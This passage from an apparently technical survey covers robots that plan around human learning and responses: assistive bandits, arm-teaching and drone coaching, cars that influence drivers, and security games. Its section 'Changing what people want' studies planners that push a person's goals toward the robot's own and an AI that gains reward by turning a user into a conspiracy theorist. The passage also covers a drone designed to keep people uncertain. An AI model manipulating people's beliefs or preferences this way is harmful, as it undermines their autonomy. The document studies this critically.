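In the short run below, the robot initially treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each drink. After $n$ cups of a drink, of which $g$ were good, it estimates that drink's success rate as $(g+1)/(n+2)$. It makes the drink with the higher estimate, and follows her request if the estimates are tied.

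| Cup | She asks for | So the last cup was | Estimate for tea | Estimate for coffee | Robot makes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tea | Bad |
| 2 | Coffee | Bad | 1/3 | 1/2 | Coffee | Good |
| 3 | Coffee | Good | 1/3 | 2/3 | Coffee | Good |
| 4 | Coffee | Good | 1/3 | 3/4 | Coffee | Bad |
| 5 | Tea | Bad | 1/3 | 3/5 | Coffee | Good |

On the fifth morning she asks for tea, but the robot gives her coffee. Her request only means that the fourth cup was bad, and one bad cup out of three isn't enough to make tea the better choice. Without the robot, she would have had tea, with an estimated one-in-three chance of enjoying it.

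Chan and colleagues also prove a limit on how well a robot can do when the human's requests are less informative. If the robot pulls a wrong arm with probability at most $f$, her requests so far must carry at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms, a robot that is right 90 percent of the time needs at least 0.8 bits. The human could provide this information even if her strategy isn't sensible, for instance by asking for the first arm after every good reward and the second after every bad one.

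This is the teaching effect from the cooking games, except that she isn't trying to teach when she follows win-stay-lose-shift. The effect also depends on her behaving as before when the robot ignores her. A real person who kept asking for tea and getting coffee might well start asking differently, and the robot would have to model that too.

### Helping with the wrong model of learning

Exact planning for a learner quickly becomes impractical. With four arms and two possible rewards, a person who keeps a tally of good and bad results for each arm could have any of about 264 million tallies after 50 rounds. (For a win-stay-lose-shift player, the planner needs only the last arm and its result, which have eight combinations.) Chan and colleagues therefore used PPO to train a neural network with a memory of past rounds. They trained a separate robot for each of six simulated humans, in games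 of 50 rounds with four arms.

Five of the humans were learners. One chose greedily but picked at random 10 percent of the time, and another played win-stay-lose-shift. A third used Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best. The fourth used upper credible limit, a strategy that favours arms whose value is still uncertain and has served as a model of human behaviour. The fifth followed the Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy. The sixth human already knew the best arm but sometimes chose another by mistake.

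Chan and colleagues then tested every robot with every human. The table shows how much the matched robot and three others changed the total reward compared with the human playing alone.

| Human | Matched robot | Robot expects mostly greedy | Robot expects Gittins index | Robot expects her to know the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
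| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With its matched robot, the win-stay-lose-shift player had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the Gittins player achieved alone. The matched robot helped all four weaker learners but slightly hurt the Gittins player. That must be a fault of the training, since a robot that simply obeyed would have changed nothing.

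A robot that assumed the learner already knew what she wanted was worse than not helping at all for four of the five learners. After five requests from the mostly greedy, Thompson sampling or upper credible limit player, it also gave the true rewards less probability than it had at the start. The best general-purpose robot expected a mostly greedy learner, and it helped every learner except the Gittins player.

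All these humans were simulated, and each followed one rule throughout. Biases can make the robot's job even harder. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a learner who avoids risk even when taking it would bring more reward. A robot that knew the exact strength of her bias and could see which type of reward she received raised her return only from 82 to 84, which was not a statistically significant gain (p = 0.058). An unbiased learner earned 100.

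### A person who is learning how the robot moves

Someone steering a robot arm for the first time knows where she wants it to go, but not how it will respond. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, let the robot take account of this and speed up her learning. Her memory is now an internal model $m$, such as her current estimate of the arm's inertia, and a function updates it from everything that has happened so far:

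$$m_{t+1} = f_L(m_0,\, x_{0:t+1},\, a^H_{0:t})$$

Chan and colleagues gave the robot the human's learning rule. Tian and colleagues instead fit $f_L$ to recordings of people getting used to a robot. They used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and trained it to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. Because $m$ can't be recorded, they inferred it from people's actions, assuming that at each moment a person chooses Boltzmann-rationally given what she currently believes.

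In general this would take far too long. Each change in her beliefs changes her whole policy, so the computer would have to solve a new planning problem at every step of every recording. It would also have to calculate how the solution changes when $m$ changes slightly. Tian and colleagues avoid both difficulties with a linear-quadratic approximation, which treats the arm's motion as linear and the person's costs as quadratic. For such problems there is a long-established direct formula for the best action.

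In one dimension, suppose she wants to bring the arm to position 0, and each unit of push moves it by $b$, so that $x' = x + bu$. Each step costs her $x^2 + u^2$. Her best push is then

$$u^* = -Kx, \qquad K = \frac{bP}{1+b^2P}$$

where $P$ is the positive solution of $b^2P^2 - b^2P - 1 = 0$. If she believes that $b$ is 1, she pushes with 0.62 units of force for each unit of distance. If she believes that it is 0.5, she pushes with 0.78. Boltzmann choice makes her actual pushes normally distributed around these values. If her pushes grow over the first minute from 0.62 to 0.78, the fit can conclude that her estimate of $b$ has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

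The robot then plans with both the arm's position and her internal model in the state. Each movement of the arm is half her command and half the robot's. When the aim is teaching, the robot's reward at each step is

$$-\lVert m - m^* \rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2$$

where $m^*$ is the truth about the arm, $u$ the movement command that the arm carries out and $u_H$ the one she gave. The robot tries to correct her beliefs while interfering as little as possible. It plans as if the fitted function gave her internal model exactly, so it doesn't need to keep a belief over what she might think.

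With simulated learners, this robot corrected their beliefs faster than practice alone, and nearly as fast as a robot that knew their true learning rule. It usually stopped interfering once their beliefs were accurate, but in the arm task it had to keep exerting effort with a learner who ignored small errors.

### Teaching people to steer an arm

Tian and colleagues then tried the method on people, who used hand gestures to steer a real arm past four points on a table while software made it drift to one side. Twelve people practised without help to provide data for the fit, and ten others took part in the test. Each of the ten steered for about three minutes with the teaching robot and about three minutes without it, with the arm drifting in a different direction each time.

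The robot began by exaggerating the drift, which made it easier to notice. People's commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones when the robot taught them (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001), but they didn't rate their performance (p = 0.689) or their understanding of the arm (p = 0.299) significantly higher. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to feel the difference.

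The robot supplied half of each movement throughout the teaching sessions, and the study did not test people without its help. The result therefore shows that people gave better commands while the robot was teaching them, but not that they would steer better alone. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the study used a single average model of learning for all of them. Tian and colleagues also warn that if the model leaves out one of a person's biases, such as a short planning horizon, the fit will attribute the bias's effects to her beliefs, and the robot may then influence her in unintended ways.

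### Coaching for performance without help

Later work made performance without help the explicit goal. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot rewarded for good results now has no reason to let anyone make the mistakes she would learn from. They reward their coach for the "value of independence", which is how well the learner would do from this moment on if the coach left:

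$$r^C(s_t, \ell_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k\, r^{\text{task}}(s_{t+k}, a^H_{t+k}) \;\Big|\; \text{no help from step } t \text{ onwards}\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the learner's hidden skill level and $r^{\text{task}}$ is the reward for performing well. The learner is rewarded for performance with the coach's help, so this is no longer an assistance game. Wang and colleagues still turn it into a POMDP by making the learner part of the environment. In their simulator she is Boltzmann-rational, with a $\beta$ that rises with her skill, and her skill changes at random after each success or failure. Beginners gain most from success, while skilled learners gain more from failure. Nobody knows how fast skill really changes, so Wang and colleagues vary the rates across simulated learners during training.

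The value of independence takes a lot of computation because it depends on what would happen without the coach, so the training rewards each rise in the learner's skill instead. Wang and colleagues prove that, if more skilled people do better alone, a coach that is at least as likely as another to raise the learner's skill at every level achieves at least as high a value of independence.

In a test of the coach, 33 people learned to race a simulated drone through gates. The coach mixes the learner's steering with an expert program's, adjusting the proportions from moment to moment. It estimates the learner's skill at each gate from how quickly she passes it. Everyone flew two laps without help, then up to 15 laps with one of three coaches (about 40 minutes), then two more without help.

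| Coach (11 people each) | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained coach | 27.9% (p = 0.005) | 3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Help that fades by a fixed rule | 11.3% (p = 0.21) | 2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Smallest correction needed to succeed | 6.2% (p = 0.62) | 1.11 (p = 0.38) |

The first group clearly improved, but it is less certain that it improved more than the others. Wang and colleagues describe the gains over the other coaches as significant, but none of the direct comparisons between coaches was statistically significant (p between 0.09 and 0.16). The fading rule may also have been at a disadvantage. It comes from *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which describes reducing help according to the driver's performance during training, whereas Wang and colleagues say their version follows a fixed curve regardless of skill.

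### When people learn to ignore the robot

People also learn to get around a robot. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), people shared a simulated road with a self-driving car programmed to slow them down. The car's design assumed that a driver would always respond to its moves in the same way. Each person encountered it 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. At first they tended to give way. By the end, the 45 online participants chose to pass the car more often, and the 10 who drove with a steering wheel got significantly further along the road (both p < 0.001). The drivers at the wheel had practised until they reached expert scores, so the change is unlikely to reflect better driving skills alone.

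Sagheb and colleagues respond by adding two hidden quantities to the state. One is the person's current strategy $z$, such as driving defensively. The other, $\varphi$, describes how she changes her strategy in response to the robot, and it can change too:

$$z_{t+1} = g_s(s_t, a^R_t, a^H_t, z_t, \varphi_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = g_l(s_t, a^R_t, a^H_t, \varphi_t)$$

A driver who slows down whenever the car merges has one value of $\varphi$. After several merges she may begin to speed up instead, which means $\varphi$ has changed. The robot keeps a belief over both quantities and approximately solves the resulting POMDP. Sagheb and colleagues show that several earlier methods are simplified versions of this model in which $\varphi$ never changes.

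Twenty drivers each met three versions of the car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The car that planned with the full model slowed people down more than either the original car or the original with random noise added to its movements (p < 0.001 for both). It also had fewer collisions at the intersection. The statistical tests appear to count every encounter as a separate data point, which would make the evidence from 20 people look stronger than it is.

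A simpler version controlled a drone that repeatedly crossed paths with 11 people walking across a room. Here $\varphi$ was the person's belief about the drone's priorities, and the drone earned a bonus for keeping the person uncertain about them. It switched at random between yielding early and yielding late. Because people couldn't work out when it would yield, it spent less time backing away from them than a drone that always yielded at the same distance.

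The drone and the teaching arm both plan with the human's knowledge as part of the state. They behaved differently only because their designers rewarded different things. The arm exaggerated its drift to help people understand it sooner, while the drone behaved erratically to keep people from understanding it.

### Changing what people want

A more serious objection is that such a planner can change a person's goals as well as her knowledge. Two simulations by Tian and colleagues show how easily this can happen. In one, a person steers a robot arm to put an object into one of three trays, without noticing that only one has room. In the other, she moves the arm straight towards a cup, although grasps from that direction tend to fail. They assume in both that "the robot knows best". The robot's reward is based on the right tray or path, whatever the person currently wants, and includes a penalty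 for overriding her.

This reward has no term for changing her mind, but the robot pushed hard early on until her goals matched its own, because after that it no longer had to work against her. A robot that planned as if her goals were fixed pushed less, kept losing reward to the disagreement, and eventually stopped pushing and followed her commands.

Few people would object to help with a full tray, and Tian and colleagues note that her underlying goal could be seen as constant, with only the means changing. But the planner treats $m$ as a list of numbers to move towards a target, and it would work the same way if those numbers described her politics. An ordinary assistance game doesn't have this problem because $\theta$ never changes, so the robot gains nothing by trying to alter it.

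Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when $\theta$ can change and the AI can influence it. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes this and rates it at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him three in a row is worth:

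- −300 by the standards he started with;
- +100 if he rates each one as he feels at the time (−100, then +100 twice);
- +300 by the standards he ends up with.

Putting his preferences into the state lets the planner predict all of this, but it doesn't determine which total the planner should maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers and find a weakness in each.

| The AI maximises | Weakness |
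|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's standards at that moment | It gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Everything, by her final standards | Her earlier wishes count for nothing |
| Everything, by her initial standards | It can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| Everything, by the standards she would have had without the AI | It can't help her improve on those, and may still influence her |
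| Satisfaction at each moment, as long as her preferences develop as they would have without the AI | It may be able to do little more than nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | It still favours clickbait, and it can't plan |
| Everything, by one set of standards considered correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Only what every set of standards she could come to hold rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Often nothing qualifies |

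The robot that knows best, from Tian and colleagues, follows the seventh answer. The fourth and seventh answers can still reward influence, even though they ignore any preferences the AI creates. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his ambition pushes him into that life.

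A shorter planning horizon removes some kinds of manipulation, because influencing someone often lowers reward at first and raises it later. With Bob, showing conspiracy theories only becomes worthwhile at the third step. But teaching also lowers reward at first, so a robot that doesn't plan far enough ahead to manipulate people may also be unable to teach them.

The objection has less force against the bandit and the drone coach. The bandit is judged by how much the person enjoys her drink and the drone coach by how fast she flies alone, and the robot controls neither. Teaching someone about an arm's drift could even pass the strict eighth test, since she wants the arm to reach its targets whatever she believes about the drift. The distinction between what a person wants and what she knows is less clear for tastes. If drinking coffee every day can make a person like coffee, the robot's choice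 of drink changes $\theta$ as well as what she knows about it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to limit the amount of influence without deciding which kinds are good. If $D_t$ measures how far the system shifts a person's preferences at step $t$, the system must satisfy

$$\sum_t D_t \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

so that it has a total budget $B$ and can't use it up too quickly. A planner could respect the budget by adding the amount already spent to its state. The difficulty is measuring $D_t$. Where preferences can't be observed directly, the proposal compares the choices that a person would make before and after. By that measure, someone who has discovered that she prefers tea looks the same as someone whom the robot has talked into it.

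## When the human has goals of her own

A driver in the next lane doesn't care whether a self-driving car reaches its exit, and an intruder wants a patrol robot to fail. In both cases the robot and the human don't share a reward function, so the robot can't count on her to choose what is best for both of them. It can still plan for her reaction if it knows roughly what she wants.

The usual model is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower responds to it. If the robot leads with plan $u_R$, the human's best response is

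$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R, u_H)$$

and the robot looks for the plan that earns it the most once she has responded:

$$\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

Let $R_H$ be the human's total reward and $R_R$ the robot's. In an assistance game the two are equal, so a perfectly rational human always helps the robot. When they differ, the planner needs her values to predict what she will do and the robot's values to score the result, as it did for the cook who overrated her chances of tossing an omelette. The robot can also benefit from commitment, even if she never makes a mistake. For example, a car that would certainly brake if she pulled out might gain by convincing her that it wouldn't.

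### Planning through a driver's response

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to driving. Self-driving cars usually predicted where other cars would go and planned to stay out of their way. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) notes that such cars may never manage to merge onto a highway, or may get stuck at a four-way stop.

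In the full game, each driver would try to influence the other. Dragan gives three reasons not to solve it: the computation is intractable, the game has many equilibria, and people don't reason this way in everyday tasks. Sadigh and colleagues assume instead that the human treats the car's plan for the next moment as fixed and chooses her best response to it. They learn her reward function beforehand from recordings of people driving in a simulator. The car plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

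This leaves one optimisation nested inside another, because every small change to the car's plan changes her best reply. To improve its plan, the car needs to know how its reward changes in total:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The last factor, her change in behaviour, is the difficult one. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, explains how to find it without solving her problem again for every small change. At her best reply, a tiny adjustment can't improve her reward, so $\partial R_H / \partial u_H = 0$. This must remain true when the car's plan shifts slightly. Differentiating the condition gives

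$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\, \partial u_R}$$

For example, suppose a driver likes to travel at 30 metres per second, and the car can move a fraction $u$ of the way into her lane. Let her reward at speed $v$ be $-\tfrac{1}{2}(v-30)^2 - 10uv$, so speed becomes less attractive as the car intrudes. Her best speed is $30 - 10u$, which has a slope of −10 in $u$. The formula gives this slope directly from the curvature of her reward (−1) and the effect of the intrusion on her incentive to go faster (−10). If she cared twice as much about keeping to her preferred speed, the slope would be −5. A standard gradient-based optimiser uses these slopes to find a locally optimal plan in close to real time.

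Ten people then drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In each of three situations, the researchers rewarded the autonomous car for a particular human reaction but did not tell it how to cause it. The car merged in front of people to slow them down, straddled two lanes to make them move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. All three reactions were significantly stronger or more common than with a control car that lacked the extra reward (p < 0.001), although people did not react exactly as the model predicted.

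The study shows that the car could provoke a reaction it was rewarded for. It is weaker evidence that accounting for the driver's response when planning improves ordinary driving, because the two cars had different rewards. Sadigh also points out that the model assumed there was only one human driver and that everyone had the same reward function. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the second assumption. Its car can inch forward at an intersection to see how a driver reacts, which reveals her driving style or attention significantly better than passive observation does.

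### A longer view of the road

The driver can choose her best reply only if she knows what the car is about to do. She can plausibly know this for the next half second, but not for a whole overtaking manoeuvre. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) therefore splits the problem into two time scales.

The "tactical" planner plans half a second ahead in steps of a tenth of a second, using a detailed model of the cars' motion. The "strategic" planner plans five seconds ahead in half-second steps, with much simpler physics. In the strategic game, the human sees only the car's current action before choosing her own, and both can react to what happens next. She is Boltzmann-rational, so the planner works backwards from the end and averages over her possible replies, as in the cooking games. Here, though, it keeps separate values for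 her and for the car.

Because the car has the human's reward function and chooses its action anew in each situation, there are no beliefs to track or conditional plans to prune. The difficulty is the number of physical situations. The two cars together have eight state variables, and dividing each into 20 values would produce 25.6 billion combinations. The simplified road needs a grid of about 74,000 points if the human stays in her lane and 227,000 if she can change lanes. Fisac and colleagues solve this simplified game in advance and store the results in a table. The tactical planner adds the stored value for the situation at the end of each short plan, so its choice of manoeuvre also takes into account what can happen afterwards.

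In simulation, the tactical planner alone failed to overtake a slower car driven by a human. With the strategic values, the robot car drove up behind her to encourage her to move over, then changed lanes and passed her if she didn't. Extending the tactical planner's horizon to two seconds and restarting its search from several different paths did not help. The planner still predicted that she would accommodate a plan she supposedly knew in advance, which suggests that this assumption about her knowledge mattered more than the short horizon.

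The car was also more cautious when it had less confidence in the human model. It overtook when the strategic driver had a $\beta$ of 1 but stayed behind her when $\beta$ was below 0.3, because a less predictable driver made a collision more likely. These tests used only a simulated driver. Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues later applied the same approach to a platoon of automated trucks and tested it in a driving simulator.

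### Aggressive cars and courteous ones

A car may cut in if its planner predicts that people will make way for it. When Fisac and colleagues let the tactical planner account for the car's influence on the human's response, as Sadigh and colleagues had done, the car sometimes tried to merge before it had passed her, and the two collided. The planner had assumed she would anticipate the merge and brake. Fisac and colleagues left the influence term out of their main experiments, which made the car less aggressive and saved computation.

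Even with an accurate model of the driver, a selfish car will make her brake whenever this saves it time. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, argue that better planning puts more weight on choosing the right objective. They add a courtesy term to the car's cost:

$$C_R = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

$C_H$ is the human's cost under the car's plan, $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is her cost in an alternative situation, and $\lambda_c$ sets how courteous the car is. If cutting in lowers the car's cost by 3 units and raises hers by 2, the car cuts in only if $\lambda_c$ is below 1.5. The car's objective doesn't reward making her better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this by citing people's loss aversion.

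In simulations, a courteous car left a larger gap when it merged, and merged behind the human if she was going fast enough. At an intersection, it waited for her to pass before turning left. Sun and colleagues also found that adding courtesy to a model of human driving brought its predictions significantly closer to the recorded paths of real drivers.

What a courteous car does depends on the alternative its behavior is compared with. Suppose a human wants to turn right into the path of a car coming from her left. If the alternative is a world without the car, or one in which the car does everything it can to help her, the courteous car slows down and lets her go first. If the alternative is that the car keeps its speed, she would have had to wait anyway, so the car can go first without being discourteous.

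Courtesy doesn't fix the error behind the collisions, because the car calculates her inconvenience using the same model that predicts her braking. If it wrongly expects her to brake, it will consider only the inconvenience of gentle braking, not the harm of a crash.

### Patrols against an imperfect attacker

In a security game, a defender has too few patrols to guard every target, so she assigns them at random. The attacker can watch long enough to learn how often she guards each target, but he doesn't know where the patrols will be on any given day. Early systems, including one at Los Angeles International Airport, assumed that he would choose the best target without error.

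Let $x_i$ be the coverage of target $i$, meaning the probability that a patrol is there. The attacker gets reward $R_i^a$ if the target is unguarded and penalty $P_i^a$ if it is guarded, so he expects

$$U_i^a(x_i) = x_i P_i^a + (1-x_i) R_i^a$$

A quantal attacker, the security researchers' name for a Boltzmann-rational one, chooses target $i$ with probability proportional to $\exp\big(\beta\, U_i^a(x_i)\big)$.

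Suppose a single boat guards either a ferry terminal or a storage pier. A successful attack on either one is worth 4 to the attacker, but the defender loses 10 at the terminal and 2 at the pier. A failed attack is worth 0 to both. If the boat guards the terminal with probability $x$, the attacker's expected payoff is $4(1-x)$ from attacking the terminal and $4x$ from attacking the pier.

A perfect maximiser attacks the pier as soon as $x$ exceeds one half. The defender should therefore guard the terminal just over half the time, which limits her expected loss to about 1. This plan works badly against a quantal attacker, because at an even split the two targets look the same to him. He attacks each half the time, and the defender's average loss is 3. She does better if she makes the terminal clearly less attractive:

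| Attacker's $\beta$ | Best coverage of the terminal | Expected loss | Loss if he turns out to be perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.66 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 60% | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Perfect | Just over 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A moderately confused attacker does the most damage here. The defender can steer a perfect attacker to the pier while giving up almost nothing. If the attacker chooses at random, she can ignore the pier, because half his attacks will fail at the guarded terminal. With a moderately confused attacker, she has to give up protection at the pier to keep him away from the terminal, and he sometimes attacks the terminal anyway.

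### Computing the best coverage

When a perfectly rational attacker switches targets, the defender's loss jumps. Planners usually handle this by solving a separate linear program for each target he might choose, or by representing his choice with integer variables. Quantal response replaces the jump with a smooth curve, so the defender can use gradients, but the curve is not convex. For $\beta = 5$, the expected loss falls by about 10 per unit of coverage at first and by about 44 near the even split, then begins to rise. With many targets, bends like these can create several local optima, and a gradient search may stop at one that is not the best overall.

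Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, avoid this by guessing the answer and checking it. Let $U_i^d(x_i)$ be the defender's expected payoff if he attacks target $i$. Her overall payoff is a fraction, with the attacker's exponential weights in both the numerator and the denominator. To check whether any plan can earn at least $r$, she can multiply out the denominator and ask whether some coverage satisfies

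$$\sum_i \exp\big(\beta\, U_i^a(x_i)\big)\,\big(r - U_i^d(x_i)\big) \le 0$$

If so, she raises $r$, and if not, she lowers it. Each check halves the range that could contain the best payoff, so ten checks narrow a range of 10 to about 0.01.

The fraction is gone, and each remaining term depends on the coverage of only one target. If the defender can assign patrols freely, a change of variables makes each check a convex problem, which she can solve in polynomial time. Yang and colleagues call this algorithm GOSAQ. But real patrols often have scheduling constraints. For example, an air marshal who flies to a city has to take the next flight from there. With such constraints, the change of variables no longer produces a convex problem.

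Their other algorithm, PASAQ, handles these cases by replacing each curve with a series of straight segments. Each check then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve these programs, though it takes exponential time in the worst case. With short enough segments, the answer is as close to optimal as desired. The US Coast Guard used PASAQ to plan its patrols in the port of Boston.

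### Modelling the attacker or hedging against him

A defender who doesn't trust any particular model of human error can use MATCH, which limits the damage from whatever mistake the attacker makes. According to De Nittis and Trovò's *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2018), the defender plans for a perfect attacker but ensures that, if he deviates from his best target, she loses at most a fixed multiple of what he loses.

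With a multiple of 1, MATCH would guard the ferry terminal 70 percent of the time. An attacker who chose the terminal over the pier would then get 1.6 less, and the defender would lose 1.6 more. Against a quantal attacker with $\beta = 1$, the defender loses 1.67 on average with this plan, compared with 1.62 with the plan designed for that attacker. MATCH doesn't need an estimate of $\beta$, but somebody still has to choose the multiple.

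Experiments with people have favoured each approach at different times. Yang, in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, found that planning for a quantal attacker beat the leading method of the time, and Yang (2012) confirmed the advantage in a more comprehensive set of experiments. MATCH then took the lead, and De Nittis and Trovò describe it as the best algorithm until 2013. That year, a revised quantal model overtook it in another round of human experiments. The revised model, SUQR, replaces the attacker's expected value with a weighted sum:

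$$\hat{U}_i^a = w_1 x_i + w_2 R_i^a + w_3 P_i^a$$

It assumes that people weigh how well guarded a target is, how much they could gain and how much they could lose, rather than multiplying payoffs by probabilities. The weights come from earlier players' choices. De Nittis and Trovò report that this predicts attacks more accurately than expected value does. The success of quantal planning therefore seems to depend on getting the attacker's values right as well as allowing for noise. MATCH can still do better if the defender has calibrated the quantal model badly.

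In later experiments based on poaching, SUQR's fitted weight on coverage came out positive, as if people preferred well-guarded targets, when they actually attacked places with moderate to very low coverage. Researchers resolved this by assuming that people exaggerate high probabilities of capture and underrate low and medium ones. This is the reverse of what prospect theory, the best-known account of how people judge risks, predicts.

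If the defender has no model of the attacker, she can try to learn the result of each patrol plan directly. In *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) trained a neural network for each game on 5,000 past plans and their payoffs, then searched for the plan it rated highest. The network didn't need the attacker's payoffs or the type of his bias. However, the attackers were simulated, and few real defenders have thousands of comparable attacks to learn from.

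### Quantal planning as insurance

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that a quantal plan can be useful even if the attacker isn't quantal. The researchers studied a defender who places decoys in a computer network to catch intruders. They built networks of 8 and 16 machines with real security flaws, and valued the machines using two versions of a standard scoring system.

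They trace most of the benefit to ties. Planning for a perfect attacker tends to leave several targets equally attractive to him, and the usual theory assumes that he then picks the one that suits the defender best. Under that assumption, an even split in the ferry example loses 1, but against a quantal attacker it loses 3, the average over the two targets. Rahman and colleagues prove that this averaging holds in general as $\beta$ grows. A tiny shift in coverage doesn't help much, since guarding the terminal 51 percent of the time still loses 2.88 if $\beta$ is 1.

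They compared the two kinds of plan for six assumed values of $\beta$, six true values and four versions of the game. The quantal plan did better in all 144 cases, including those where the defender had badly misjudged $\beta$. In the larger network under the newer scoring system, it reduced a loss of about 77 points by at most half a point. Under the older system, ties led to much larger losses, and the conventional plan did about 17 points worse than its theory predicted.

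Rahman and colleagues then tested a single quantal plan, designed for $\beta = 2$, against 18 simulated attackers. The plan beat the conventional one against 12 of them, including attackers with normally distributed noise and one who, among nearly tied targets, chose the worst for the defender. It lost by only 0.12 to 0.24 points against attackers who concentrated on a single target, and effectively tied in the other two cases. Using the quantal plan therefore risks little in this game, but the benefit is usually small.

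The paper also reports gains of 46 to 175 percent across 25 variations of the payoffs. These gains are hard to reconcile with the main results. The variations include the standard settings, where even a gap of 17 points on a loss of about 80 would be a gain of only 21 percent. All the attackers were simulated, and none learned from earlier attacks.

### What a follower's mistakes reveal

To plan for the human's response, the robot has to know what she wants. Noise can help because it reveals how strongly a person prefers one option to another, as Chan and colleagues showed. If the boat guards the terminal 76 percent of the time and $\beta$ is 1, about 11 percent of attacks hit the terminal and 89 percent hit the pier. The natural logarithm of the ratio of pier attacks to terminal attacks is 2.08, which is how much more the attacker expects to gain at the pier.

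Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, turn this into a general method. Suppose the leader has $m$ possible actions, knows $\beta$ and can see the follower's exact choice probabilities. The leader can then recover everything about the follower's payoffs that affects his behaviour by observing his responses to $m$ suitable strategies, however many actions the follower has. With perfectly rational followers, the number of observations needed can grow exponentially in the worst case.

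In a security game, three defender strategies are enough to learn how much the attacker values each target, if that value changes linearly with the target's coverage. Two unknown numbers describe each of the $n$ targets, but adding the same amount to every target's value has no effect, so only $2n-1$ numbers must be learned. Each strategy reveals $n-1$ differences between targets, so two strategies give $2n-2$, one too few, and a third supplies the missing one.

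The extra information can matter a great deal. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower has two actions, worth 1 and 0.9 to him whatever the leader does. If he takes the better action, the leader earns 0.9 from her first option and 1.1 from her second. If he takes the worse one, she earns 100 from the first and −99 from the second. Against a perfect follower, she should choose the second option. But a noisy follower with $\beta = 8$ takes the worse action 31 percent of the time, so her first option is worth about 32 on average and her second about −30. A leader who had only watched perfect followers couldn't learn how close the two actions are in value to him.

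In practice, the leader sees the follower's individual choices rather than their probabilities, so she has to estimate how often he takes even his rarest action. The number of observations she needs is inversely proportional to that action's probability. As the follower becomes more rational, his mistakes become so rare that learning slows again. When the follower nearly always picks the same action, Wu and colleagues change the leader's strategy at random, hoping to make his choice less obvious. This helped in their simulations, but it helped less as the follower approached perfect rationality.

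## Which cases have fast algorithms

Some of the planners described so far finish in a fraction of a second, while others run out of memory on a cooking task with four recipes. Complexity theory helps show which of these difficulties a better algorithm could remove. It classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size.

In this theory, an algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, known as polynomial time. Four classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

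- P contains the problems that a fast algorithm can solve.
- RP contains those that a fast algorithm can solve with the help of random choices, if it never says yes wrongly and finds a true yes at least half the time.
- NP contains those where a fast algorithm can check the evidence for a yes, such as a proposed route or schedule.
- PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

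Each class contains the ones above it. Most researchers believe that P, NP and PSPACE all differ, but nobody has proved it. A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class.

### A human whose policy is fully known

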